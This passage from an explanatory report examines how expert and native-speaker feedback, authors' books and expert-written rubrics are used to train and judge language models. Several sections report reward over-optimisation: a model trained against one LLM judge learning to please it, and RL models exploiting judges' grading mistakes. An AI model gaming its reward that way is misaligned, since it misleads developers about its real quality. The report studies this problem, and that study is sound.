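The team next used the Qwen3-4B judge as a reward model to train another copy of Qwen3-4B. They left out localised factuality because the judge was weak there. For each of 3,000 prompts, the model wrote eight answers, the judge scored them in pairs, and each answer's reward was its average score.

Native speakers of ten language varieties, including US English, French, Thai and both forms of Hindi, then compared answers from before and after training. The Llama 4 Scout judge, which had been trained on the same ratings but was not used in this training, made the same comparisons.

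| | Average score before | Average score after | Gain | Preferred the trained model | Preferred the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native speakers | 3.31 | 3.67 | 0.36 | 55.7% | 35.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout judge | 3.36 | 4.22 | 0.86 | 69.7% | 9.6% |

The judge overstated the gain by half a point, more than doubling its apparent size, even though it was the LLM judge closest to the native speakers. Across all 47 varieties, GPT-4.1's scores showed a gain of 1.16.

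The judge and the native speakers gave the original model almost the same score, so they disagreed almost entirely about the trained model. This looks like over-optimisation, because the model had learned to write what one judge rewarded, and a second judge trained on the same ratings probably rewarded some of the same features. Whitehouse and colleagues suspect that LLM judges favour a "stylistic caricature" of native writing.

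Still, native speakers preferred the trained model overall. It is less clear how much of the improvement came from the original ratings, because the study compared the model before and after training, and an untrained judge might have produced some of the same gain.

### Faults that models and tests miss

LLM judges can only penalise bad phrasing if they notice it. In *M-GATE*, Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026) tested whether models notice grammatical errors in 30 languages, which are more clear-cut than bad phrasing. Three professional linguists per language wrote sentences meant to fool models, and a sentence qualified only if it fooled at least two out of five. One Finnish example, about a trip to Thailand, has *Thaimaaseen* where the correct form is *Thaimaahan*. The researchers then chose the hardest 100 sentences in each language, half with an error and half without.

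The best of 53 models scored 0.36 on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and the median was about 0. Models missed errors more often than they flagged correct text. Yet many translated well, and Burkert and colleagues conclude that models write a language better than they judge it.

The paper's results on errors that nobody had selected for difficulty qualify this conclusion. Models that did badly on the hard sentences scored between 0.68 and 0.94 on these errors, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.94, compared with 0.36 on the hard sentences. Current models are therefore good at spotting ordinary mistakes but often miss those chosen to be difficult for them. Many of the hard sentences contain mistakes that native speakers often make, and models may have learned these as normal usage. For such sentences, a linguist who knows the official rule is more useful than an ordinary native speaker,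 who might also accept the error.

Standard tests can miss foreign-sounding prose altogether. In *MultiSynt/MT*, Idahl, Tiedemann and colleagues (2026) used several machine translation systems to translate a huge sample of English web pages into 36 languages, then trained small language models on the results. Native speakers of seven languages had rated one family of these systems well above another. But the choice of system made almost no difference to the models' scores on a set of mostly multiple-choice tests in Swedish. Multiple-choice tests don't measure how a model writes.

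So the team also had the models continue 100 unfinished sentences in each of five languages. An LLM judge compared the continuations and this time rated the models trained on better translations higher. It did not rate any of them as less fluent than models trained on text originally written in the language.

In blind comparisons, however, human raters more often preferred the models trained on native text in Swedish, Finnish, Dutch, Danish and Spanish. Bokmål, the more common of Norway's two written standards, was the only case where they more often preferred the models trained on translations. These findings are preliminary because there were only 482 judgements, half of them in Swedish. On a test of completing Norwegian idioms, models trained on native text scored higher throughout. These experiments concern the text used in initial training and did not use feedback to train the models.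 The results do suggest that a model can gain a lot of knowledge from translated English and still miss the idioms.

### Synthetic examples as a substitute

Good examples for fine-tuning are scarce in many languages, so developers often have one model write them for another. *Polyglot Teachers* (Miranda, Vulić and Korhonen, 2026) compared how well ten models wrote such examples in six languages, using automatic measures of the examples and of the models trained on them. Size was a poor predictor of how well a model did, and Llama 3.1 70B came ninth, well behind a 4-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3.

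They then tried Tagalog, which the rankings had not included. Replacing publicly available examples with ones written by GPT-4o mini changed the results by less than half a percentage point, but examples from better-chosen models improved them. Miranda and colleagues warn that translating prompts from English can introduce unnatural phrasing and cultural references that don't fit. They recommend collecting new data alongside synthetic data for languages with very little text.

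*The Art of Asking* (Mora, Aryabumi and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the cultural problem with an English question about Thanksgiving food. The answer lists American dishes when the German version of the question keeps the word "Thanksgiving", and German dishes when it uses *Erntedankfest*, the German harvest festival. A further rewrite asks about Christmas, which matters more in Germany.

The team, at the AI company Cohere, had a model rewrite translated prompts this way in 12 languages. A model trained on prompts rewritten only to sound more natural won 64% of creative-writing comparisons against one trained on plain translations, according to an LLM judge. Adapting prompts to the local culture and making some harder raised this to 67%. Human annotators also favoured the version with both changes, but they checked only two languages, both with plenty of training data.

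Models can evidently do part of a native speaker's job in languages they already handle well. In Basque and Welsh, though, the rewrites for naturalness led to lower maths scores than plain translation. Mora and colleagues say native speakers should ideally inspect samples of the data. They also warn that LLM judges may favour translated text because they were trained on so much of it.

### Which languages still need native speakers

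None of these papers establishes which languages still benefit from native speakers' feedback. To find out, a developer could train two copies of a current model that differ only in whether they learn from native speakers' judgements, then have other native speakers compare them in each language. MENLO comes closest to this test, but its human comparison used a small model, and an average gain across ten language varieties could hide one with no gain.

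The evidence is better on whether models preserve meaning. Burkert and colleagues had models translate English sentences into another language and back, and LLM judges scored how much of the meaning survived. On a scale from 0 to 1, German, French and Portuguese averaged between 0.87 and 0.89, while Fijian, Quechua and Guarani averaged about 0.3. Newer models have narrowed the gap. Over the study period, the average for the ten languages with the least text rose from 0.33 to 0.51, while the average for those with the most rose from 0.82 to 0.85.

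The strongest models also preserved the meaning of most idioms when translating into French and back. But a translation gets full marks if "it's raining cats and dogs" comes back as "it's raining heavily", and nobody checks how the French in between sounded. High scores in French therefore can't show that French speakers have nothing left to correct. The voice agents' errors in 2026 were in Spanish, Portuguese, Hindi, Korean and Mandarin, which are among the world's most widely spoken languages.

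In Fijian or Quechua, speakers would have to correct the meaning as well as the phrasing. A model that has seen little of a language is also poorly suited to writing or judging examples in it, so substitutes for native speakers are likely to be weakest in the languages where models need the most help. A language can still score well with little presence on the web. Maltese makes up about 0.003% of the pages in Common Crawl, a large web archive, yet it scored 0.74 for meaning. Burkert and colleagues point to the curated translations and institutional support that come with being an official EU language.

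## Models trained on authors' books, tested against trained writers

Models seem to have learned from Maltese translations of EU documents, which the translators wrote for human readers. Models might also learn literary style from novels. A published book is the result of years of drafting and editing, and a developer can train a model on it without asking the author to rate or correct anything. If that works as well as feedback, developers have less reason to hire writers.

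Tuhin Chakrabarty, who also led the work on LAMP, and Paramveer Dhillon tested the idea in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* They recruited 28 writers, 27 of whom had or were pursuing a Master of Fine Arts. Five doctoral students in English literature helped the researchers choose 50 acclaimed authors, from Virginia Woolf to Sally Rooney, and a passage by each. The writers could choose which authors to imitate, and three writers imitated each author. For each imitation, the writer received 20 excerpts from the author's work, a description of the author's style and a detailed summary of the chosen passage, then wrote their own version in 200 to 450 words. They had no time limit and earned $75 per piece.

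GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro got the same instructions. The researchers also fine-tuned 30 copies of GPT-4o, each on the complete works of a different living author from the study. They bought the e-books, cut them into short passages and had the ordinary GPT-4o summarise each one. They then trained each model to produce the author's passages from the summaries, leaving out the passage they planned to use in the test. Each fine-tuned model contributed one excerpt.

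The same 28 writers then served as expert judges, alongside 131 lay judges with college degrees. No writer judged their own work. Each comparison paired a human excerpt with an AI one, both unlabeled. Judges chose the better-written excerpt or, with the original passage in front of them, the one closer to the author's style. Three experts and five lay judges voted on each pair, and the majority decided.

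### How the experts' preference reversed

A companion paper by Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, tests the same excerpts on a larger lay audience of 516 readers. Its expert judgements appear to be the same as those in the first paper, so it is not an independent replication. It is still useful alongside the first paper because it analyses individual choices. The table gives the percentage of choices that favoured the AI excerpt.

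| Judges | Quality, prompted | Quality, fine-tuned | Style, prompted | Style, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of three experts | 17.3% | 62.2% | 28.0% | 81.1% |
| Majority of five lay judges | 56.0% | 68.9% | 47.3% | 80.0% |
| Individual experts | 27% | 58% | 29% | 74% |
| Individual general readers | 57% | 70% | 51% | 80% |

The experts preferred the human writing in 82.7% of comparisons when the models were only prompted, but preferred the AI's writing in 62.2% after fine-tuning. Lay judges tended to prefer the AI's writing for quality in both conditions, but were evenly split on style until the models were fine-tuned.

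The experts agreed less than their majority votes suggest. Individually, they chose the human excerpt 73% of the time before fine-tuning and 42% afterwards. Individual experts chose Claude's prompted excerpts for quality 43% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 33% to 54%, so they may not have preferred the human excerpts to Claude's. They chose GPT-4o's and Gemini's only 19% of the time. The researchers fine-tuned only GPT-4o, and its share of majority votes for quality rose from 12% to 62%.

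The companion paper describes the experts as having an eight-fold preference for the fine-tuned models' style, based on an odds ratio of 8.16. This doesn't mean that they chose the AI excerpt eight times as often. They chose it 74% of the time, or about 2.9 times as often as the human one. The paper divides the odds that the AI excerpt wins by the odds that the human excerpt wins, and in a choice between two, each is the inverse of the other. The division therefore squares the ratio:

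$$\frac{0.741/0.259}{0.259/0.741} \approx 2.86^2 \approx 8.2$$

For quality, the paper's odds ratio is 1.87, which corresponds to experts choosing the AI excerpt about 1.4 times as often.

The confidence interval for that last preference runs from 52% to 64%, so it only just excludes an even split. It accounts for the same reader judging many pairs, but not for the same text appearing in many pairs. There were only 30 fine-tuned excerpts, and each was compared with three human ones. Accounting for this would probably widen the interval enough to include 50%. The evidence that experts preferred the AI's imitation of style is much stronger. On quality, it's safer to conclude that fine-tuning removed their preference for human writing than that it made them prefer the AI's.

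The experts' agreement on quality rose from 0.41 to 0.67 (Fleiss's kappa) after the models were fine-tuned, although their overall verdict was closer to even. Since the experts usually agreed on which excerpt in a pair was better, the fine-tuned models must have clearly won some comparisons and clearly lost others.

### What changed in the prose

One of the passages, by the Nobel laureate Han Kang, describes a woman giving birth alone in winter. When prompted to imitate it, GPT-4o compared the baby's brief life to "a candle flickering in a relentless wind", the kind of ornamental simile that LAMP's writers kept removing. The fine-tuned model simply described what the mother did, writing that she "filled the biggest rice bowl with water" and put it on the gas burner to boil.

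Fine-tuning didn't always make the prose plainer. Tony Tulathimutte writes dense, profane comedy about people who spend too much time online. When prompted to imitate him, GPT-4o compared the passing weeks to an overcooked spaghetti noodle, and two of the three experts singled out that comparison as bad. The fine-tuned model's version was full of jokes and internet slang, and all three experts preferred it to the human excerpt. One praised its "much more idiosyncratic narrative voice".

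Fine-tuning also made the excerpts harder to detect as machine-written. Pangram, a detector of machine-written text, flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts, but only one of the 30 fine-tuned ones (3%) and none of the human ones. Before fine-tuning, experts tended to reject the excerpts that Pangram scored as most likely to be machine-written. To test whether clichés could explain this, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.1 list the clichés in each excerpt, kept those that two of the researchers agreed on, and calculated what share of the words they made up. This share accounted for 16.4% of the link between Pangram's score and the experts' choices. Adding two other features of style raised the figure to 25.4%, so most of the link remains unexplained. After fine-tuning, clichés explained almost nothing, but by then there was hardly any machine-looking text left for experts to reject.

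The researchers also replaced any fine-tuned excerpt that left out part of the required content or copied the original, then had the ordinary GPT-4o correct grammar, awkward phrasing and logical inconsistencies. The human writers had no copy-editor, and one of their published excerpts contains the misspelling "fanatasizing". Neither paper measures how much difference the clean-up made.

It is also unclear how much the models learned from the books during fine-tuning. Tulathimutte had published only two books, while the researchers had 22 by Haruki Murakami, but the amount of text made no detectable difference to how often readers preferred the AI. Two books may be enough, or GPT-4o may have already absorbed these authors' work in its original training, and fine-tuning mostly brought it out. Liu and Mireshghallah (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, found that fine-tuning models on Murakami's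 novels alone led them to reproduce text from books by more than 30 other authors. GPT-4o may even have already seen the test passages, since the researchers could remove them only from the fine-tuning data. A fairer test would use an author whose books came out after the model's original training.

### Why expert and lay judges disagreed

Every judge had to explain each choice and quote from the excerpts. The experts' explanations averaged 126 words and the lay judges' 79. Lay judges often praised writing that flowed well or was easy to follow, and described its emotional effect in general terms. One complained that the sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace were unbearably long, although Wallace is known for long sentences.

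Experts wrote more about point of view, imagery and what a passage left unsaid. In a pair of excerpts imitating Annie Ernaux, two experts admired a narrator who says she didn't know what yogurt was. Both faulted the other excerpt for explaining too much, and one objected that it kept spelling out the class difference.

These habits help explain why lay judges liked the prompted models, whose prose is smooth and makes its meaning explicit. But lay judges didn't prefer all machine writing. One found the fine-tuned imitation of Tulathimutte hard to follow and preferred the human excerpt for its simple language. The experts preferred the imitation because it was less smooth.

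The general readers barely agreed with one another (kappas between 0.08 and 0.26). Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon attribute this to varied tastes. They excluded people who rushed or who used AI to write their explanations, so carelessness is probably not the main reason, though it's hard to rule out. The experts agreed with one another more, but they had studied in similar programmes, so their agreement doesn't prove they were right. One expert told the researchers that the "homogenizing voice of AI" was no different from the homogenising effect of American writing degrees.

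The first paper found no significant gap between expert and lay judges after fine-tuning and concluded that their preferences had converged. The companion paper, which had 516 general readers, did find a gap: general readers chose the fine-tuned models' excerpts for quality 70% of the time and experts 58%. Fine-tuning led both groups to prefer the AI's excerpts, but general readers still chose them more often.

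### What the choice of judge would do to a model

Neither paper trained a model on these judgements, but the effect can be calculated with the Bradley-Terry formula. General readers preferred GPT-4o's prompted prose to the trained writers' 62% of the time, so a reward model fitted to their choices would score GPT-4o's prose about 0.5 points higher on average. Experts preferred GPT-4o's prose only 19% of the time, so a reward model fitted to their choices would score it about 1.4 points lower. Reinforcement learning would then encourage GPT-4o's usual style if it used the general readers' reward model and discourage it if it used the experts'.

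Pooling the two groups' judgements would hide the experts' objections. In the companion study, 19 general readers and three experts judged each prompted pair, and GPT-4o would win about 56% of the judgements if all counted equally. However many judgements a developer collects from the same mix of people, it still has to decide whose taste the model should follow. Using only experts has the opposite drawback, since the reward model trained on LAMP's edits did not predict ordinary users' votes.

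Averaging can also hide disagreement within a group. In *How Creative is AI writing?*, Asano and Bastos (2026) asked 58 readers of Japanese fiction, most of them with a literary background, to rank four endings for each of 25 stories. The author wrote one ending, ChatGPT-4 wrote one from a bare prompt and one from a detailed prompt, and the author and ChatGPT-4 produced the fourth together. First place earned 10 points and last place earned 1. The joint endings averaged 145.0 points, the authors' own 139.6, the detailed-prompt endings 134.6 and the bare-prompt endings 130.7. The differences among the top three could be due to chance.

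The human endings drew both the warmest and the harshest responses, while the joint endings rarely scored very high or very low. In follow-up discussions with seven people, some called the joint endings polished but unoriginal. Asano and Bastos conclude that AI reduced variation more than it raised quality. Training a model on average rankings like these would do little to encourage writing that some readers love and others hate.

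Despite their literary background, the Japanese readers also judged prompted AI more favorably than the American experts had. The studies differ in language, task and level of training, so it's hard to say why. Some of the Japanese stories were by amateurs, which may have made the human endings easier to match.

### Imitation and original work

The American experiment compared AI imitations of famous authors with other people's imitations, not with the authors' own writing, because judges might have recognised the originals or found them online. Students preferred the AI imitations to the human ones. Literary Hub's *When AI Tries to Sound Like Us*, which introduces an interview with the novelist Vauhini Vara, wrongly describes them as preferring the AI imitations to the writers themselves.

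Imitation is also an odd measure of a writer's skill. The writers had spent years trying to develop their own voices, and *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* acknowledges that they may not have been very good mimics. The fine-tuned models had trained on an author's complete works, whereas the writers had 20 excerpts and whatever they remembered from their reading. One writer later said they had regarded the task partly as paid work with limited time, even though there was no deadline.

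The task also left out much of what a novelist does. The summary supplied the characters, the events and often the meaning of the scene, so neither people nor models had to invent a story. In the blog post *a simple question about ai and art*, the writer benmauk asks why nearly all attempts to show that AI can produce literature rely on short, "vibe-based excerpts" and models trained to copy particular professionals. The researchers answer that voice and style matter in a work of any length, and that models could not yet keep a long narrative coherent. This is a reasonable defence of the experiment, but the results can't be extended to whole books, because a model that writes good sentences in Rooney's style might still be unable to plan the next chapter.

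Within these limits, finished books replaced feedback. No author corrected the models' drafts, and the excerpts still satisfied experts who had rejected GPT-4o's ordinary prose. But each model learned one existing voice. Neither study tested whether training on many authors would give a model a good voice of its own or improve the prose of a general assistant. Nor did either compare training on books with training on edits, on the same task with the same judges. Edits may have an advantage because they correct faults in the model's own drafts, which novels don't identify.

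### Who did the work and who was paid

Fine-tuning a model on one author and generating 100,000 words cost between $25 and $276, with a median of $81. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon calculate that the median is 99.7% less than the $25,000 a writer in the study would earn for the same number of words. The $81 covers only the raw text, not the work of planning a book, choosing among outputs and editing them into something publishable. It also excludes the cost of writing the books the model learned from, which supplied most of the expertise.

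Evaluating the models cost more than training them. Experts earned $75 for ten quality judgements and $100 for ten style judgements. Each fine-tuned excerpt needed nine of each, or about $158 per author, roughly twice the median cost of training a model and generating a novel's worth of text. General readers would have been cheaper, but they already liked the quality of the prompted prose, so their judgements would have given the researchers much less reason to change it.

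The researchers interviewed 21 of the writers who had supplied the competing excerpts, and some questioned their own judgement. One worried about having chosen what was easier to read over what was more unusual. Another asked, "What's the thing that is mine alone?" Before the interviews, each writer had received 15 comparisons, all of which the AI had won, so they were reacting to a one-sided sample.

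The authors whose books trained the models received only their share of the e-book sales. Copyright protects their sentences but not their style, so the US legal dispute is mainly about whether a developer may copy books for training without a licence. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, a 2025 case brought by 13 authors, the judge ruled for Meta but accepted that AI-written books could harm authors by flooding the market. He thought well-known authors were less at risk. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon argue that their results contradict this, and that fine-tuning a model on an author's books to imitate that author should not count as fair use. If courts agreed, developers would need permission, which authors could charge for.

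The experiment is weaker evidence about sales than about taste, because the readers didn't know who had written the excerpts and weren't spending their own money. One interviewed writer expected creative writing to survive because people like a name attached to it. If so, readers might prefer an imitation of Rooney in a blind test and still buy Rooney's next book. They might also buy the imitation if it were cheap enough. Neither paper tested what readers choose when they know the author and the price.

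## Grading checklists written by experts as training rewards

Training on an author's books takes none of the author's time, but it only works if someone has already written what the model should imitate. For example, nobody has written the ideal weekly rota for a particular Indian restaurant, but an experienced manager could list what a good one needs. If the manager writes that list as a rubric, an LLM judge can use it to grade any number of rotas.

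The restaurant comes from ComplexConstraints, a collection of prompts and rubrics that the data company Surge AI released in June 2026. In Surge AI's description, the owner needs a dishwasher on every night shift and extra serving staff whenever a new employee is training, and cannot assign anyone to prepare pork if their religion forbids it. The owner has 18 constraints in all, and many matter only in combination.

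A rubric spells out the expert's reasons, which a comparison of two rotas doesn't, and the expert writes it only once. If training uses the prompt five times and the model writes eight rotas each time, the judge applies the criteria to 40 rotas, and the expert doesn't have to read any of them.

An expert's checklist only helps if the judge applies the criteria as the expert meant them. Language models failed at this in *Art or Artifice?*, but it used the same tests for every story, including whether the story had meaning below the surface. ComplexConstraints has a separate rubric for each prompt, and a criterion such as whether a staff schedule includes a dishwasher on Tuesday night is much easier to check.

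### Writing a rubric and testing it on the judge

*ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas et al., 2026) describes how Surge's experts write grading checklists. An expert drafts a prompt based on real professional work, along with a reference answer, and then uses that answer to write 10 to 40 criteria. A second expert reviews the result independently, and a senior reviewer settles any disagreement.

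Before writing criteria, the expert reads several models' answers and restates what the user wants and why. Surge AI gives the example of a user who asks for the last three characters of each filename to get the file extensions. For "photo.jpeg", that gives "peg". A criterion that took the request literally would reward this useless answer and penalise one that split the filename at the final dot.

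Checklist writers also have to decide how finely to divide a task. The usual advice is that each criterion should test one thing, but Mehta and colleagues warn against following it too strictly. Suppose an answer should give an expense claim in pounds, to the penny. If the currency, decimal places and amount were separate criteria, an answer with only the amount wrong would still earn two-thirds of the credit. Surge's checklist writers therefore aim for the smallest unit that still means something to the user.

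The author then tests each criterion on an LLM judge. The author grades an answer by hand and checks that the judge gives the same verdict, then edits the answer to reverse the correct verdict and checks again. One criterion required a poem to avoid alliteration, and the judge flagged "his heart", in which both words begin with h. The author rewrote the criterion to specify poetic alliteration, which repeats the initial consonants of stressed sounds, and the judge then gave the right verdict on both versions. For factual criteria, authors include the correct answer in the criterion so that the judge doesn't have to recall it.

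Writing a grading checklist takes a different skill from judging an answer. A restaurant manager might see at once what is wrong with a rota but describe it in words that a model misreads.

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) used *Autorubric*, an open-source tool for this kind of grading, to measure how often a judge misapplies criteria that people wrote. On college chemistry exams that people had already marked against a checklist, Google's Gemini 3 Flash agreed with the human marks on 78.0% of 819 decisions, or 80.7% when it saw five marked examples first. An older and much smaller model, fine-tuned on human marks, had reached 86.8%. Surge's judge may do better, since the exam's criteria had not gone through anything like Surge's flip test, but Mehta and colleagues don't report how often their judge is right.

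Grading mistakes matter more in training than in testing, because a model trained with reinforcement learning can learn to exploit them. *Precision over Diversity* (2026) compared training on constraints that a program can check, such as a word limit, with training on constraints that need an LLM judge. Models trained only on program-checked constraints did better, even when tested on constraints that need a judge. The judge often missed broken constraints, so training rewarded bad answers.

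Mehta and colleagues raise the opposite problem. A program that checks for commas will pass nonsense that has no commas, and they cite work in which models trained on a small set of such rules failed to follow new ones. Surge's flip test is meant to keep a program's accuracy while covering what users care about. Nobody has trained two models on the same prompts, one with the flip test and one without, so it's unclear how much the extra work helps.

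### From verdicts to a reward

Mehta and colleagues turn the judge's verdicts into a single number, with separate terms for criteria that an answer must meet, criteria that earn a bonus and criteria that carry a penalty:

$$r = \frac{1}{|C_{\text{req}}|}\sum_{c \in C_{\text{req}}} s_c \;+\; \frac{\alpha}{|C_{\text{bonus}}|}\sum_{c \in C_{\text{bonus}}} s_c \;-\; \frac{\beta}{|C_{\text{pen}}|}\sum_{c \in C_{\text{pen}}} (1 - s_c)$$

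Here $s_c$ is 1 if the judge finds that the answer meets criterion $c$ and 0 if not. $|C_{\text{req}}|$ is the number of required criteria, and likewise for the other two groups. The developer chooses $\alpha$ and $\beta$, which set the sizes of the bonus and the penalty. A group with no criteria contributes nothing.

Suppose the checklist for a rota has 20 required criteria, four bonus criteria and five penalty criteria, with $\alpha$ at 0.2 and $\beta$ at 0.5. The model's rota meets 18 of the required criteria, which gives 0.90. It earns one of the four bonuses by suggesting who could cover for illness, which adds 0.2 × 0.25, or 0.05. But it assigns pork preparation to someone who can't handle pork, which triggers one of the five penalties and subtracts 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.10. The reward is 0.85.

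Penalizing an answer for violating criteria is equivalent to rewarding it for respecting them, if the training method scores each answer relative to other answers to the same prompt, as many reinforcement learning methods do. The penalty term equals $\beta$ times the share of penalty criteria that the answer respects, minus $\beta$, and the constant $-\beta$ cancels out when answers are compared. With those methods, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ only set the weight of each group of criteria.

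In the ComplexConstraints training run, Surge made every criterion required and set both numbers to zero. The reward was the fraction of a prompt's criteria that the response met, so all of them counted equally, which can produce odd priorities. In another ComplexConstraints prompt, four members of a film crew have tested positive for COVID, and the model's tasks include writing a memo that doesn't name them. The rubric has 33 criteria. If one criterion covers the names, revealing the names loses about 3% of the maximum reward, the same as a formatting mistake.

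Partial credit gives a weak model something to learn from. If all of its answers to a prompt fail and every failure scores zero, training cannot favour one answer over another. In a separate project on long office-style tasks, Surge AI switched from pass-or-fail rewards to credit for each criterion, and the share of tasks that produced any training signal rose from 16.8% to 82.7%.

### What training on the rubrics achieved

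Surge trained Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, on about 900 of its 1,000 training prompts. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini was the judge. Surge then tested the model on the remaining prompts and on two other benchmarks, AdvancedIF and MultiChallenge, which include long conversations.

| Test | What the score counts | Before | After | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out ComplexConstraints prompts | Criteria met | 57.9% | 73.4% | 15.5 |
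| AdvancedIF | Tasks with every criterion met | 28.2% | 36.6% | 8.4 |
| MultiChallenge | Tasks passed | 41.1% | 51.2% | 10.1 |

Surge ran the training only once, and Mehta and colleagues advise readers not to rely on the exact figures. They also emphasise that the trained model nearly matched a Qwen3 model with about 60 times as many parameters, which had not had this training and met 73.9% of the criteria. The comparison somewhat favours the small model, because it was a "thinking" version that reasons at length before answering and the large one was not.

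The 15.5-point gain is the weakest evidence of the three, because the held-out prompts had the same authors and the same kind of judge as the training prompts. A model that had learned to produce whatever the judge scores highly would also have done well on them. In MENLO, scores from a related judge overstated the model's improvement. Surge AI acknowledges the problem and puts more weight on the other two benchmarks.

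Mehta and colleagues describe AdvancedIF as written independently, but Surge AI says elsewhere that it helped Meta build the benchmark, so MultiChallenge is the better test. The biggest improvement on MultiChallenge, 22.1 points, was in following an early instruction throughout a conversation, although every training prompt was a single message. In one example, a user asks for answers of no more than three sentences and, eight turns later, wants complete instructions for photographing the Milky Way. The untrained model wrote five sentences on all four attempts, and the trained model wrote exactly three. Surge suggests that tracking 19 requirements in one prompt (the median in its training set) is much the same skill as remembering them over many turns. This is plausible, but the team didn't test it.

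Surge's researchers read a sample of answers from before and after training and found no systematic decline in quality. They did not have people compare the two models' answers blind, whereas native speakers did this for MENLO.

Rubrics have also worked for a larger model. Surge trained GLM 4.6, which has 355 billion parameters, in CoreCraft, a simulated company where a model uses software tools to deal with customers. After training, GLM 4.6 completed 36.8% of new CoreCraft tasks, up from 25.4%, and it gained 4.5 to 7.4 points on three benchmarks from other developers.

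### A smaller run that declined

Rao and Callison-Burch used 402 AdvancedIF prompts, each with about seven expert-written criteria, to train and test a different version of Qwen3-4B. They set aside 81 prompts for testing and trained on the rest five times. Based on the run's settings, Gemini 3 Flash judged about 12,800 answers on a total of about 95,000 criteria, for about $12. That excludes the more expensive work of writing the rubrics, which experts had already done.

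The average training score rose from 0.774 in the first pass to 0.825 in the third, then fell in the fourth and fifth. Unstable training is a more likely explanation for the fall than over-optimisation, because the score is the reward itself, which over-optimisation would not lower. Rao and Callison-Burch don't establish the cause.

They tested the model every five steps and reported the best of ten results, which came from the middle of the run. The average score on the 81 test prompts had risen from 0.756 to 0.795, and the number of perfect answers from 21 to 30. Picking the best of ten results on the same prompts exaggerates the gain. When a second judge, GPT-5.4-mini, graded fresh answers from both models, the gain was only 0.023, which could easily be due to chance. Style and format improved most, while some problems with content and facts remained.

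A rubric can also improve a model's output without training. Rao and Callison-Burch had a small model write peer reviews of ten scientific papers from a vague one-line instruction, and its reviews scored 0.47. A second model saw which criteria the reviews had failed and rewrote the instruction. The score rose to 0.85, compared with 0.82 for an instruction curated by an expert. With a different judge, the expert's instruction scored slightly higher, at 0.78 against 0.74. The machine-written instruction was roughly as good as the expert's, at least when the rubric had already defined a good review.

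### Passing every criterion

The ComplexConstraints leaderboard that Mehta and colleagues report is stricter than the training reward because a model gets credit for a prompt only if its answer meets every criterion. If a model meets each of 20 criteria 95% of the time and its failures are independent, it will meet all of them about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). At 99% for each criterion, it would meet all of them about 82% of the time.

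Small differences between models therefore look large. In June 2026, GPT-5.5 passed 38.7% of prompts and its predecessor, GPT-5.4, passed 4.9%. If every prompt had the average of 21 criteria and failures were independent, the models would have met about 96% and 87% of the criteria.

Real failures are correlated, because an early mistake in a rota or a budget spoils everything that depends on it. Rao and Callison-Burch's untrained model met about 76% of the criteria. If its failures had been independent, about one answer in eight would have met them all, but about one in four did.

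Models have improved quickly on this benchmark. Gemini 3.1 Pro led in June with 40.4%. In August, Surge AI ranked GPT-5.6 Sol first with 50.5%. By late November, Surge AI's *Benchmarks* listed six models above 70%, led by Gemini 4 Hydrogen at 73.7%. The newer leaderboard doesn't define its score, so these figures may not be strictly comparable. On GDP.pdf, another Surge benchmark, Surge's leaderboard lists Gemini 4 Neon at 53.4%. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, gave it 33.4%, counting only attempts that met every criterion.

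As models improve, a rubric becomes less useful for training them, because a model learns nothing from a prompt whose criteria it always meets. Surge has since turned to longer professional assignments. Its DAYJOB: Tax, released in October 2026, has 50 of them, with client records in which the model must find unflagged problems. The best model scored 15.6% in late November, so there is still plenty of harder work for experts to write criteria for.

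Meeting more criteria doesn't always make an answer better. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max scored higher than Qwen 3.7 Max on ComplexConstraints (45.5% versus 33.5%) but lower on Antidote (990 versus 1052), for which doctors, lawyers and engineers grade everyday answers. On the usual Elo scale, the newer model would be expected to beat the older one in only about 41% of comparisons. For creative and business writing, Surge has professional writers judge the models directly.

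### Rubrics written by physicians

Medicine has a much larger collection of expert criteria. OpenAI released HealthBench in 2025 to test how well models handle health conversations. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries helped build it. It has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria, or about ten per conversation. The conversations are realistic simulations. Models generated some, and people wrote others to expose models' weaknesses.

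The criteria carry different weights, unlike those in Surge's training run. TechRound reports that each can add as many as 10 points, or subtract points if the answer would mislead the user. A physician can therefore penalize a dangerous omission far more than an awkward sentence.

GPT-4.1 applies the criteria. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that GPT-4.1's verdicts agreed with doctors' about as often as doctors agreed with each other. A judge could hardly be expected to agree with doctors more often than that, but the agreement rate doesn't show whether GPT-4.1 or the doctors were right when they disagreed.

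In the same tests, doctors could improve on answers from OpenAI's models of September 2024, but answers from the newer GPT-4.1 and o3 scored higher than doctors' own. In April 2026, OpenAI released a successor, *HealthBench Professional*, based on conversations that doctors had with a version of ChatGPT for clinicians. OpenAI chose examples that were difficult for its current models. Even so, The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that GPT-5.4 beat doctors who had unlimited time and internet access.

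These results don't mean that physicians are no longer needed to write rubrics. At least three physicians wrote and revised each rubric in *HealthBench Professional*, over three phases, so together they could notice things that one doctor would leave out of one answer. Checklists also favour thorough answers, and a model can write at length more easily than a busy doctor can. OpenAI tries to limit this advantage by deducting 1.47 points out of 100 for every 500 characters beyond 2,000.

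OpenAI presents both collections as tests, not as training rewards. Its physicians have continued to review model responses, more than 700,000 in total according to *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT*. Their comments become new rubrics for measuring later models.

### Whether experts have to write the rubrics

Surge AI sells the kind of work that its research recommends, so it has an interest in showing that experts' rubrics are worth paying for. Its *Blog* describes collecting human feedback for Anthropic, running human evaluations for Microsoft and writing maths problems for OpenAI. Because of this interest, it matters what the company's experiments compared.

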